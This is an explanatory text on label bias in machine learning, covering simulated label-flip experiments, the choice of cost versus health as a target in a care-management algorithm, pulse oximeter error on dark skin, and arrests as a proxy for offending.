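The reference labels for the Adult data were simulated, which limits what the result proves. Li and colleagues chose at random which women's labels to change, so nothing in the features distinguishes those women. Judged by the simulated labels, a model that reproduced the original labels perfectly would be wrong about roughly a fifth of women and right about every man. The gap was therefore almost bound to widen somewhat as the model learned the original labels better. The tweet experiment is stronger evidence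 because both sets of labels came from real annotators, although the observed labels were a deliberate worst case. Its reference labels were majority votes by crowd workers told to consider context, and they may contain some bias too. Li and colleagues conclude that developers should look for label bias before relying on data collection, not that collecting data is pointless.

### How much damage each bias does

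Ceccon and colleagues compared undersampling and label bias directly, using five tabular datasets and two sets of medical images. To simulate undersampling, they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training and validation data. To simulate label bias, they flipped the same proportions of that group's positive labels to negative in those data. They left the test data unaltered and trained each model ten times.

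The table shows how many percentage points lower the true positive rate was for the disadvantaged group than for the advantaged one. The last column measures how well the other features reveal a person's group, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The results in the table are for logistic regression, a simple standard model.

| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Unaltered | Whole group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | Strength of proxies |
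|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Adult (income), unmarried people | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), African Americans | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Crime (local violence), non-white group | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 0.98 |
| Folktables (employment), non-white people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |
| German (credit risk), people aged 25 or under | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |
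| NIH (chest disease), women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin tumours), dark-skinned people | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |

In the Adult data, flipping a fifth of women's positive labels did as much damage as leaving out all the women. In most of the other comparisons, removing a group had little effect, and in four of them the gap narrowed.

Label bias did the most damage where group membership could be predicted from the features. In the course example, a model that can't distinguish A from B spreads the error over both groups and predicts 25% for each, whereas one that can puts the full error on B. In COMPAS and Folktables, where the proxies for group were weak, the true positive rate of the advantaged group fell as well, so the gap between groups grew less or not at all. A small gap in those datasets therefore doesn't mean the label errors were harmless.

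Ceccon and colleagues also report that, with a fifth of the positive labels flipped, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training gave a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons. This evidence is weak, because in five of the six the difference was smaller than its standard deviation. The test labels also came from the original datasets, which may have biases of their own. The researchers removed people at random, so the results don't cover sampling that depends on the outcome. They warn against using their findings to justify neglecting inclusion. They advise saving scarce, high-quality data from disadvantaged groups for testing, where it can reveal a problem, rather than using it for training.

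Ceccon and colleagues propose summarising a dataset in a Data Bias Profile with three measures. The first two are the difference between the groups' shares of the data and the strength of the proxies. The third measures label bias by comparing how well a model ranks positives above negatives for each group, both within the group and against members of the other. In their tests, each measure responded mainly to the bias it was meant to detect, though the label bias measure barely changed on COMPAS. They did not test feature bias, which can also raise the label bias measure. In the course example, that measure is 0 when nothing is wrong and 0.21 when a third of B's finishers have the wrong label and the model is given the group. But it also reaches 0.17 when every label is right and the entrance test scores B too low.

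### Training labels, thresholds and test labels

Biased labels can do harm at several points. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) separated two of them in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, using models that classified breast tissue in mammograms as dense or not dense. They picked one group of images and changed the label to "not dense" for 30% of the patients in its second-densest category. Some groups were random, so the model couldn't recognise them, while others came from different scanner manufacturers, which a model could identify perfectly.

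After training, the researchers used separate validation data to set a threshold at which the model would wrongly flag 10% of the negatives. When the biased labels affected Hologic scanners, which produced 89% of the images, the model found 89.8% of dense cases on those scanners with clean validation labels but only 51.8% with biased ones. Dense cases mislabeled "not dense" counted as false alarms when the model flagged them, so the threshold had to rise to keep the false alarm rate at 10%. A developer in this position could recover most of the loss with clean validation labels alone.

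Clean validation labels did little for a small group. Fujifilm scanners produced 2.7% of the images. When the training labels for those images were biased, the model's true positive rate on them fell from 92.3% to 72.8% with biased validation labels and to 75.0% with clean ones. The many Hologic images largely determined the common threshold, which was too high for the Fujifilm images. Such a small group probably needs better training labels or its own threshold.

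The researchers in these experiments inserted the errors themselves, but Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) studied real ones in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*. Their dataset of 1,506 breast cancer scans has two outlines of each tumour, one by an expert and one by a program. They trained a model on the expert outlines of 349 patients from each of three age groups, then scored how well its outlines overlapped with the expert ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.040 lower for the youngest patients than for the oldest. When they scored the model against the program's outlines instead, the gap appeared to be 0.056, so biased test labels can exaggerate a disparity as well as hide one. Training on the program's outlines widened the gap measured against the expert outlines to 0.066.

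Since the groups were the same size, a shortage of young patients could not explain the original gap. Giving each group the same mix of easy and hard cases barely changed the gap, which was then 0.036. The researchers conclude that young patients' tumours, which were larger and more varied, are harder to outline. Their attempt to rule out sensitivity to label quality is less convincing, because they swapped in the program's outlines only where these were already good, and one of the two swaps still raised the gap to 0.057.

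Many datasets have no second set of labels. In their later work on skin lesions, Parikh and colleagues treat one such dataset as exploratory only, because nobody can tell how much of any difference between skin tones comes from label error.

### What each bias does to fairness criteria

Developers often respond to a disparity by requiring the model to meet a fairness criterion. In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) analyse which criteria a model still meets in reality after meeting them on faulty data. They consider a firm that accepts everyone whose score passes a threshold, which can differ by group. The firm wants equal acceptance rates (demographic parity), equal true positive rates or equal false positive rates across groups.

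| Fault in the data | Equal acceptance rates | Equal true positive rates | Equal false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people in the disadvantaged group labelled unqualified | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Unqualified people in the advantaged group labelled qualified | Holds | Generally fails | Holds |
| Features of the disadvantaged group read low | Generally fails | Holds only if qualified people's features are right | Holds only if unqualified people's features are right |

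The lost certificates show how a criterion can stay accurate despite label errors. Suppose the provider admits all high scorers. It admits 250 of B's 300 true finishers, a true positive rate of 83%. The records contain only 200 finishers, but because the losses were random, about 167 of them scored high, which is also 83%. However, the recorded dropouts include 100 people who finished, so the false positive rate appears to be 42% when it is really 36%. Acceptance rates are unaffected because they don't depend on the labels. If the site had mostly lost the certificates of low scorers, the recorded true positive rate would be wrong as well.

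A firm can meet a fairness criterion and still make wrong decisions. When qualified members of the disadvantaged group are labeled unqualified, the firm sets its thresholds too high for both groups and turns away people it should accept. Liao and Naghizadeh tested this on credit scores of white and Black Americans by lowering the recorded repayment rates of the Black group. Without a fairness criterion, the lender would have rejected the whole Black group even at fairly low levels of label error. Every criterion they tried prevented that. Thresholds rose less when the criterion was equal true positive rates than when it was equal acceptance rates, so equal true positive rates seems the better criterion when label bias is the only problem.

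One simulation of feature error made the scores of qualified people in the disadvantaged group too low and left the other scores unchanged. The criterion of equal false positive rates held, but the other two criteria failed. If a lender had mistaken this for label bias and required equal true positive rates, that criterion would have appeared satisfied in the lender's own data but failed in practice.

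## Choosing what to predict when the real target is not recorded

A lender has a record of who repaid, though it may contain errors. But often nobody records the outcome a model is meant to predict, such as a patient's need for care or whether a defendant reoffends. Developers then have to train on a proxy label, and they usually have several to choose from.

### A procedure for choosing the target

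Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, explain how health organisations can check the models they already use. Their approach also suits a new model, and the part that concerns the target comes down to five steps:

1. Write down the decision that the model will inform.
2. Name the ideal target, meaning the information that would help most with that decision, whether or not anyone records it.
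3. List the recorded outcomes that could stand in for it.
4. For each candidate, ask what affects it besides the ideal target, and whether that influence differs between groups.
5. Train a model on each plausible candidate and compare the results.

The people who use a model may not know what it predicts. In the playbook's example, the head of a hospital team describes a "risk engine" that finds patients who need attention. That "risk" means next year's medical costs is explained only in the developer's promotional material. To work out what the model should predict, it is more helpful to ask what the team does with the scores. The team enrols the highest-scoring patients in a programme of extra care, so the ideal target is needs that extra care can meet.

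The decision also determines which errors matter most. A place in a care programme is expensive, and giving it to someone who doesn't need it takes it from someone who does. In an emergency department, a first assessment is quick and inexpensive, so missing a critical condition is much worse than a false alarm. For a project on emergency triage, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues asked doctors and nurses to list the conditions they would not want to miss. They translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes in the hospital's records. By that measure, the existing triage index detected critical conditions much more reliably in White patients than in Black patients.

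The table gives some of their examples for the fourth step.

| Decision | Ideal target | Recorded outcome | What else affects the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to see first in an emergency department | A condition that needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating of urgency and the resources the patient will probably use | Use of resources varies with race and insurance |
| Where a patient should go after leaving hospital | Ability to live at home without help | Physical mobility and daily activities | The same physical limits are harder to live with on a low income |
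| How to schedule clinic appointments | Choosing not to attend | Any missed appointment | Some people face more obstacles to attending |
| Who should get preventive care | Onset of a disease | A diagnosis code on an insurance claim | Doctors, hospital billing and insurance differ |

An influence that affects everyone alike does little harm to a ranking. If all medical prices rise by 5%, the same patients still have the highest costs. The trouble comes from influences that differ between groups. Suppose each chronic condition adds $3,000 to a patient's yearly costs, but patients in group B cost $1,800 less than patients in group A with the same number of conditions. A perfect forecast of costs gives a score of $12,000 to a patient in A with 4 conditions. A patient in B needs 4.6 conditions to get the same score, since (12,000 + 1,800) / 3,000 = 4.6. In general,

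extra need at the same score = d / k

where d is the shortfall in the proxy at equal need and k is how much the proxy rises with each unit of need. Nothing in the formula depends on the model's accuracy, so a better forecast of costs would not close the gap.

To check for such a gap in real data, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues recommend plotting the average of the ideal target at each score, with a separate line for each group. Without label bias the lines should coincide:

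E[Y* | R, A] = E[Y* | R, B]

where R is the model's score and E means the average. The plot requires some measure of Y*, which seems to defeat the purpose, since Y* is what nobody recorded. In practice a database often contains several rough measures of it, and a team can repeat the plot with each. If the lines separate in the same direction every time, the proxy is probably at fault. The team can then retrain the model on one of those measures. If none is good enough, the remaining options are to collect new data or to stop using the model.

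Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts that organisations can name their goals in advance. He draws on Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that public administrators learn what they value by comparing specific policies, rather than settling their values first and then looking for a policy that serves them. But a predictive model needs an explicit goal from the start. If nobody supplies one, the technical staff may choose whatever is easiest to predict.

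This is a good reason to treat the procedure as a loop. Each model from the fifth step would select a different set of patients, so people can compare the models as specific policies. A hospital that dislikes both sets has learned something about its ideal target and can go back to the second step.

### How an algorithm for extra care came to favour White patients

The playbook grew out of an earlier study of cost as a proxy for need. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial algorithm that hospitals and insurers use to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex needs additional support, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

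The algorithm takes a year of insurance claims and predicts the patient's total medical costs for the following year. Its inputs include age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of scores qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

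Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, claims and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They found that the scores were well calibrated for cost, so an audit that compared the model with its own label would have found little wrong. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

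The health records, however, showed that Black patients at the 97th percentile of the score had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests, which don't depend on how doctors record diagnoses, also showed that Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

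Hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year. The difference was $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

Comparing group averages would have suggested the opposite. Black patients cost more on average, at $8,442 a year against $7,540 for White patients, because they were sicker, with 1.9 active conditions against 1.2. Checking whether an influence on a proxy differs between groups therefore requires comparing people with the same level of need.

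Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to see a doctor even with insurance, for example because of transport, work or childcare. They also suggest that race may affect care directly, through discrimination or a lack of trust. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Patients with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

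### A simulation and a retraining experiment

The study contains two easily confused estimates of how much the choice of label matters. The first is a simulation that leaves the algorithm as it is and changes who gets selected. Obermeyer and colleagues compared a White patient just above a cut-off with a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the cut-off were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

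That figure measures the size of the bias but isn't an estimate of what a better model would achieve. The swaps use the conditions patients turned out to have in the year the algorithm was predicting, and no model has that information when it assigns a score.

In the second exercise, the researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. The models had the same inputs, again without race, and differed only in their label. One predicted total costs, another avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

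| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but none did badly on the others. The top group from the model trained on chronic conditions had about 40% more of the chronic illness and 27% less of the spending than the top group from the model trained on total costs, and almost the same share of avoidable costs. The Black share of the group rose from 14.1% to 26.7%. The selected patients were also sicker, which matters because a higher Black share alone would not be evidence of less bias. A model could raise that share by picking Black patients at random.

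The two exercises start from different models. The 17.7% is from the commercial algorithm, which its manufacturer trained on national data, and the 14.1% is from a new cost model trained at one hospital, so it would be a mistake to say that retraining raised the Black share from 17.7% to 26.7%, or that it fell short of a target of 46.5%.

Doctors' judgement did little to correct the algorithm. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random while keeping the same enrolment rate at each score, the figure would have been 18.3%, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. A human reviewer is therefore a weak safeguard against a badly chosen label, at least when the reviewer mostly sees patients the model has already flagged.

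### The case for cost

There were good reasons to predict cost. Insurers record costs for every patient in a standard form, and sicker people do generally cost more. The programme also exists partly to save money, so it makes sense to look for patients who will be expensive. The rest of the industry made the same choice. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it judged them by how accurately they predicted costs.

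Wanting to save money is a weaker reason to predict total costs than it seems. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management saves money by preventing sudden crises that put people in hospital, but it increases spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that mainly wants to save money should therefore predict avoidable costs, and by that standard the model trained on chronic conditions did about as well as the one trained on total costs.

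A stronger argument for predicting cost is that every alternative is distorted too. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues admit this about the measures they prefer. A patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, and a clinic can measure blood pressure only in people who come in. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, a count of chronic conditions also understates their need, and the true gap at the 97th percentile was larger than the recorded 4.8 conditions against 3.8. Avoidable costs may instead overstate their need. Black patients in the study made more emergency visits than White patients (0.35 a year against 0.19) but fewer outpatient visits (4.31 against 4.94), and some of those emergency visits may reflect poor access to ordinary care as well as worse health.

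Some of these labels are more distorted than others. Diagnoses and blood tests depend on access to care, but spending also depends on what doctors order, what hospitals charge and how much treatment a patient accepts. For a programme meant to help the sickest people, chronic conditions seem a better label than spending. A team can also combine several measures in one index so that no single distortion dominates, but it then has to decide how much weight to give each.

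Even a perfect measure of need might be the wrong target, because it predicts benefit only if the patients with the greatest needs gain the most from extra care. Hospitals assume that they do, and Narayanan explains how such an assumption can fail. Two students may be equally likely to drop out of college, one because he is struggling with the work and the other because he plans to start a company. Only the first has much use for academic counselling. Predicting who will benefit requires evidence about what happens to similar people with and without the help, such as the results of a randomised trial. Few organisations have that evidence, so need often remains a proxy for benefit.

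### Patients' reports instead of doctors' grades

Sometimes the biased label is an expert's judgement, and the people it describes can supply a better label. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* presents a model for knee pain as an example of machine learning designed to remedy a disparity. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays on the 0-to-4 Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which was developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the US report more pain than other patients with the same grade.

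The extra pain has two possible explanations, which call for different treatment. It may come from outside the knee, for instance from stress, in which case surgery won't help much. Or the knee may have physical damage that the scale doesn't measure. A model trained to reproduce radiologists' grades could not distinguish the two, because its grades would also leave out that damage.

The model's developers therefore trained a neural network to predict, from the X-ray alone, how much pain patients reported in each knee. They had data on 4,172 people with knee arthritis or a high risk of it. They trained the network on 25,049 X-rays of 2,877 of these people and tested it on the other 1,295. Patients' reports were the main label, but the network also learned to predict the radiologists' grades and other markings, which helped it learn medically meaningful features.

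On a 100-point pain scale, Black patients' scores were 10.6 points worse than those of other patients. Among patients with the same Kellgren–Lawrence grade, the difference was 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9% of the disparity (95% confidence interval 3% to 16%). Among patients with the same score from the network, the difference was 6.1 points, so the network accounted for 43% (33% to 56%). The network also accounted for more of the differences in pain by income and education than the grade did.

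Reported pain has distortions too. *Radiographic Knee Osteoarthritis and Knee Pain*, which used data from five racial and ethnic populations, found that X-ray grades are strongly associated with pain, but also lists expectations, current mood and social environment among the things that affect how people respond to pain. A model that predicted pain from a patient's whole medical history could learn the effects of all of these. The knee model used only an X-ray, so it could learn the effects of mood or expectations only if they were associated with something visible in the image.

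An X-ray might still reveal a patient's race or weight, and the network could have used these to predict pain. The developers checked for this and found that the network's scores predicted pain better than the grades did, even within racial and socioeconomic groups. They did not establish which features of the knee the network uses. Its scores explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades.

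The choice of label could affect who gets a knee replacement. The developers considered a rule that offers surgery to patients with severe pain and severe arthritis. 11% of Black patients' knees would qualify if radiologists' grades determined which arthritis was severe, compared with 22% if the network's scores did, with the same total number of knees counted as severe. Nobody has tested whether the additional patients would benefit from surgery.

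The new label helped even when the training set included no Black patients, but it helped more when the set was diverse. When the network was trained without Black patients, its scores reduced the racial disparity 2.3 times as much as the grades did. Scores from networks trained on diverse sets of the same size reduced it 4.9 times as much as the grades did, on average.

### Comparing labels before building a model

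Training a full model on every candidate takes time and data. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, propose a quicker check called AEquity. It relies on an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct it. The method has four stages:

1. Take a small sample with equal numbers from each group, and sort the patients by a candidate label, for example into high and low risk.
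2. Train an autoencoder on patients from one group who have the same label, using larger and larger samples, and record how the reconstruction error falls.
3. From the shape of that curve, estimate how many patients the network needs in order to learn what this group looks like. The base-2 logarithm of that number is the group's AEq value.
4. Repeat this for the other group and for each candidate label, then choose the label with the smallest difference between the groups.

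A good label should pick out similar patients in each group. If the Black patients labeled high risk are much sicker than the White patients labeled high risk, the two groups' data will probably differ in structure, and one group will be harder for the network to learn.

Gulamali and colleagues tried the method on the care management problem with a sample of 1,024 patients, half of them Black. When total costs defined the high-risk group, the AEq values of Black and White patients differed by 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52). Because the values are logarithms, one group needed about 1.4 times as many patients as the other. The difference was also significant when avoidable costs defined the group. For active chronic conditions, the interval was −0.04 to 0.16, so the data are compatible with no difference. That interval lies entirely below the one for total costs, which is good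 evidence that the two labels behave differently.

Among low-risk patients, the groups differed significantly under all three labels, though the difference was smallest when the label was chronic conditions. Changing the label may have left some bias in place. Gulamali and colleagues suggest that low-risk Black patients were a more varied group. If so, reducing the bias would require more data as well as a better label.

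They also applied AEquity to a US health survey to compare death within different periods as a label. The AEq difference between Black and White participants was 1.00 for death within one year (0.83 to 1.17) and 0.60 for death within five years (0.52 to 0.68), the smallest of the periods they tried. But the two labels measure different risks, and a clinic deciding whom to see this month may need the one-year outcome despite its larger difference.

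AEquity's main weakness is that it uses a neural network to test whether the selected patients are similar, and never measures their need. A sound label could produce a large difference between two groups with the same level of need, because they may have different illnesses. The difference could also be small for a poor label, if it selected similar but relatively healthy people from both groups. The care management result also comes from a problem whose answer was already known. AEquity seems most useful for deciding which candidate labels to examine further, after people who understand the decision have listed them.

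### What has changed since 2019

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer. The company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients nationwide and found the same problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, without changing the inputs or the training method. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. The researchers hoped that a future version of the product would include such improvements, but the trial doesn't establish that hospitals ever received one.

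Government Technology identifies the product as UnitedHealth Group's Impact Pro. It reports that New York's financial services and health departments wrote to the company on 25 October 2019, within days of the study's publication, telling it to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. They argued that an algorithm that relies on past spending appears to favour White patients, who have had better access to care, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. UnitedHealth replied, correctly, that the researchers had confirmed its cost model was "highly predictive of cost", but the regulators had objected to using cost at all.

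In 2021, after working with dozens of organisations, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues wrote that biased algorithms were in use throughout the US healthcare system, and that the bias came far more often from predicting the wrong target than from predicting the right one poorly.

Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, still predicts spending to decide how much to pay private insurers for each member. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* describes a formula that estimates each person's spending from demographic characteristics and diagnoses, in a system that accounts for more than $450 billion a year. Spending is easier to defend as a target here than in care management, because the aim is to estimate how much money an insurer will need. But the formula is fitted to past spending, so if a group has received too little care, the payments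 for its members may be too low for insurers to provide more.

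## Handling outcomes that are recorded unevenly or only for some people

Once developers have chosen a target, they depend on whoever or whatever records it. A blood oxygen level comes from a device, a diagnosis from a clinic and an arrest from a police force. None of these records everyone equally well. Sometimes an earlier decision, such as refusing a loan, means there is no outcome to record.

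### Pulse oximeters and skin pigmentation

A pulse oximeter usually clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. Blood that carries oxygen absorbs the two colours in different proportions from blood that doesn't. For each colour, the device divides the part of the signal that pulses with the heartbeat by the steady part. It then calculates the ratio

R = (red pulse / red baseline) / (infrared pulse / infrared baseline)

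and converts R into an oxygen level using a curve that comes from experiments.

The division would cancel the effect if skin dimmed each colour by a fixed proportion, but melanin, the skin's pigment, absorbs red light more than infrared, and some red wavelengths more than others. In *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues (2025) tested this on pigs with both pigmented and unpigmented skin. In pigmented skin the red signal responded less to changes in oxygen, so the output changed less. An oximeter with this fault would read too high when a patient's oxygen falls. The experiment supports this explanation, but it used the researchers' own device on pigs, so it can't show how large the error is in patients.

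In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues studied how often oximeters miss low oxygen in hospital patients. They compared oximeter readings with arterial blood tests taken within ten minutes of them, and used patients' race as a stand-in for skin colour. At the University of Michigan Hospital, when the oximeter gave a reassuring reading of 92% to 96%, the blood test showed a level below 88% for 11.7% of readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. In intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

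*Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, which covered 87,971 patients, also found that pulse oximeters' accuracy differed between racial groups. Higher rates of low oxygen that the oximeters missed were associated with more deaths and organ dysfunction. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a meta-analysis, found the evidence insufficient for firm conclusions about whether the missed cases caused this harm.

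Sjoding and colleagues' figures give the share of reassuring readings that are wrong, but a developer who uses the reading as a label also needs ε⁺, the share of patients with low oxygen who get a normal reading. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) estimated ε⁺ for five fingertip devices that England's National Health Service had supplied to Covid patients at home. The study collected 11,018 pairs of readings and blood tests from 903 intensive care patients and measured their skin tone with an optical instrument. At the same true oxygen level, readings were on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for patients with light skin.

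Even a small difference like that matters, because many patients have oxygen levels close to the cut-off. Martin and colleagues counted a true level of 92% or less as low, and checked how often devices still read above 94%. The device with the widest gap did so in 26.9% of cases for light skin and 62.2% for dark skin. If 100 patients in each group had low oxygen, the records would show it for about 73 patients with light skin and 38 with dark skin. False alarms were rarer for dark skin, so ε⁻ differed in the opposite direction.

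Martin and colleagues found that all five devices read too low at high oxygen levels, where a higher reading could be closer to the truth. They therefore reject the simple view that oximeters work worse on dark skin. The error also varied between devices. A developer therefore can't repair an old dataset by subtracting the same amount from every dark-skinned patient's reading. The figures may differ for people at home, because critically ill patients often have poor circulation, which can make the error worse.

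### Why biased oximeters can pass their tests

Regulators have mostly judged oximeters by a measure that barely registers this bias:

A_RMS = √(bias² + spread²)

Bias is the average error, and spread is the standard deviation of the errors around that average. With a spread of 2.5 points, an unbiased device scores 2.5 and one that reads 1.5 points too high scores 2.9. Both meet the limit of 3 in the 2013 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The guidance required at least 15% of test participants to have dark skin but did not define dark skin. It recommended only about ten participants, so a manufacturer might test the device on just two people with dark skin, according to *Reducing global inequities in medical oxygen access*.

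In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that recommends at least 150 participants, measurements of their skin tone, and a limit on how much the bias varies with skin tone. Martin and colleagues think the limit may be too loose because it would allow a difference of 1.5 points. That is about the largest difference they found, and differences of that size or smaller were associated with large gaps in missed cases.

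Even so, few existing devices may meet the new criteria. In *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment*, 28 of 34 oximeters passed the 2017 international standard when tested on 24 people each, but only one passed the criteria expected from the FDA. More devices passed with larger groups of participants, and 11 of the 34 read higher on dark skin than on light, so failing the criteria doesn't necessarily mean that a device is biased.

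Manufacturers don't yet have to meet the new criteria. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) is a non-binding draft marked "Not for implementation". In October 2026, finalising it was only a second-tier priority for the FDA's coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

### The same reading as a feature and as a label

The error in an oximeter reading is easier to find when the reading is a feature than when it is a label. If a hospital uses readings to predict which patients with pneumonia will die, it can find the error by comparing the predictions with the actual deaths. If a model instead learns to detect low oxygen from the sound of a patient's breathing, with the reading as its label, a test against the same readings would count the model as correct when it misses the same cases of low oxygen as the oximeter.

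The consensus recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* include documenting how each label was produced and which labels are at high risk of bias. They list instruments that perform differently between groups as one possible cause of bias. For oximeter readings, the make and model of the device would be important to record.

An arterial blood test gives a more accurate label, but it is painful and few patients have one. Putcha and colleagues cite a study of emergency patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung condition, in which only 1.1% had the test. Doctors presumably order it mostly for patients they are worried about. A developer who switches to blood tests therefore gets better labels, but for a smaller and less representative set of patients.

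### Diagnoses depend on who gets a test

A disease enters the records only if the patient sees a doctor and the doctor looks for it. Imagine two towns where 2% of people have a cancer that only screening can find. Half the people in the richer town get screened, but only a quarter in the poorer one. The records will show rates of 1% and 0.5%. A model trained on these records would direct more screening to the richer town, where doctors would then find more cancers, widening the gap in the next year's records.

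Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, warn of this feedback loop for thyroid and breast cancer, whose recorded rates are inflated in affluent communities compared with underserved ones.

Deaths are harder to miss, but they also depend on care. Paulus and Kent consider a model that predicts which intensive care patients will die, trained on data from many hospitals. Some hospitals treat patients less aggressively or less well, so the types of patient they see will have higher death rates. If doctors elsewhere use the model to decide when treatment is futile, they may stop treating such patients too early, and the deaths that follow would seem to confirm the prediction.

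Developers can record "tested negative" and "never tested" as different values. This lets them treat the unknown outcomes as missing, though it doesn't reveal which untested patients were ill. If the test is cheap and safe, they can also offer it to a random sample of untested patients.

### Arrests for violent crime

An arrest depends on the police much as a diagnosis depends on a doctor. Ample evidence shows that racial minorities in the US face a higher risk of arrest for crimes that police actively look for, such as drug and traffic offences. Some researchers therefore recommend evaluating risk assessment tools on arrests for violent crime, where the police have less discretion. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examines whether those arrests are a reliable label.

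The data came from the FBI's National Incident-Based Reporting System, in which police forces record the offences they know about, including those that lead to no arrest. They covered about 3.5 million violent offences in 16 states from 2007 to 2016. Each offence had one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White. The table shows the share of offences that led to an arrest.

| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
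|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Much of the gap comes from where the offences took place, and these figures don't fit the simple explanation that police arrest Black offenders too often. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black. In Nashville and its surroundings, 54% led to an arrest and 57% of the offenders were Black. Police in each area arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates, but combining the two areas produces a gap of 15 points. Detroit had the same effect on the figures for Michigan. Within the 16 states, the gap for simple assault averaged 6 points. Some differences remained within individual police forces.

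Fogliato and colleagues then adjusted for details such as injuries, weapons and whether the victim knew the offender. White offenders still had about 27% higher odds of arrest for robbery and slightly higher odds for assault, with no significant difference for rape or murder. The researchers warn against treating these numbers as the effect of race. The estimates changed in size and sometimes in direction depending on which cases they included. White offenders were typically more likely to be arrested when the victim was White, but for rape and simple assault the pattern seemed to reverse when the victim was Black.

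One possible explanation is that police put less effort into solving crimes against Black victims. Another is that people in areas with a history of heavy policing are less willing to help the police. Police forces may also record crimes differently or follow different rules on when to make an arrest. The data were not detailed enough to choose between these explanations.

The study also can't show whether arrests understate violent offending by Black people in the country as a whole. Victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019, some arrests are wrongful, and the data record most Hispanic people as White. Earlier research found that the racial mix of people arrested for violence roughly matches the mix that victims describe in surveys. This match is a reasonable argument for using arrests to compare national averages, but it doesn't make arrests a good label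 for individuals, because a person's chance of arrest depends heavily on where they live and what they did.

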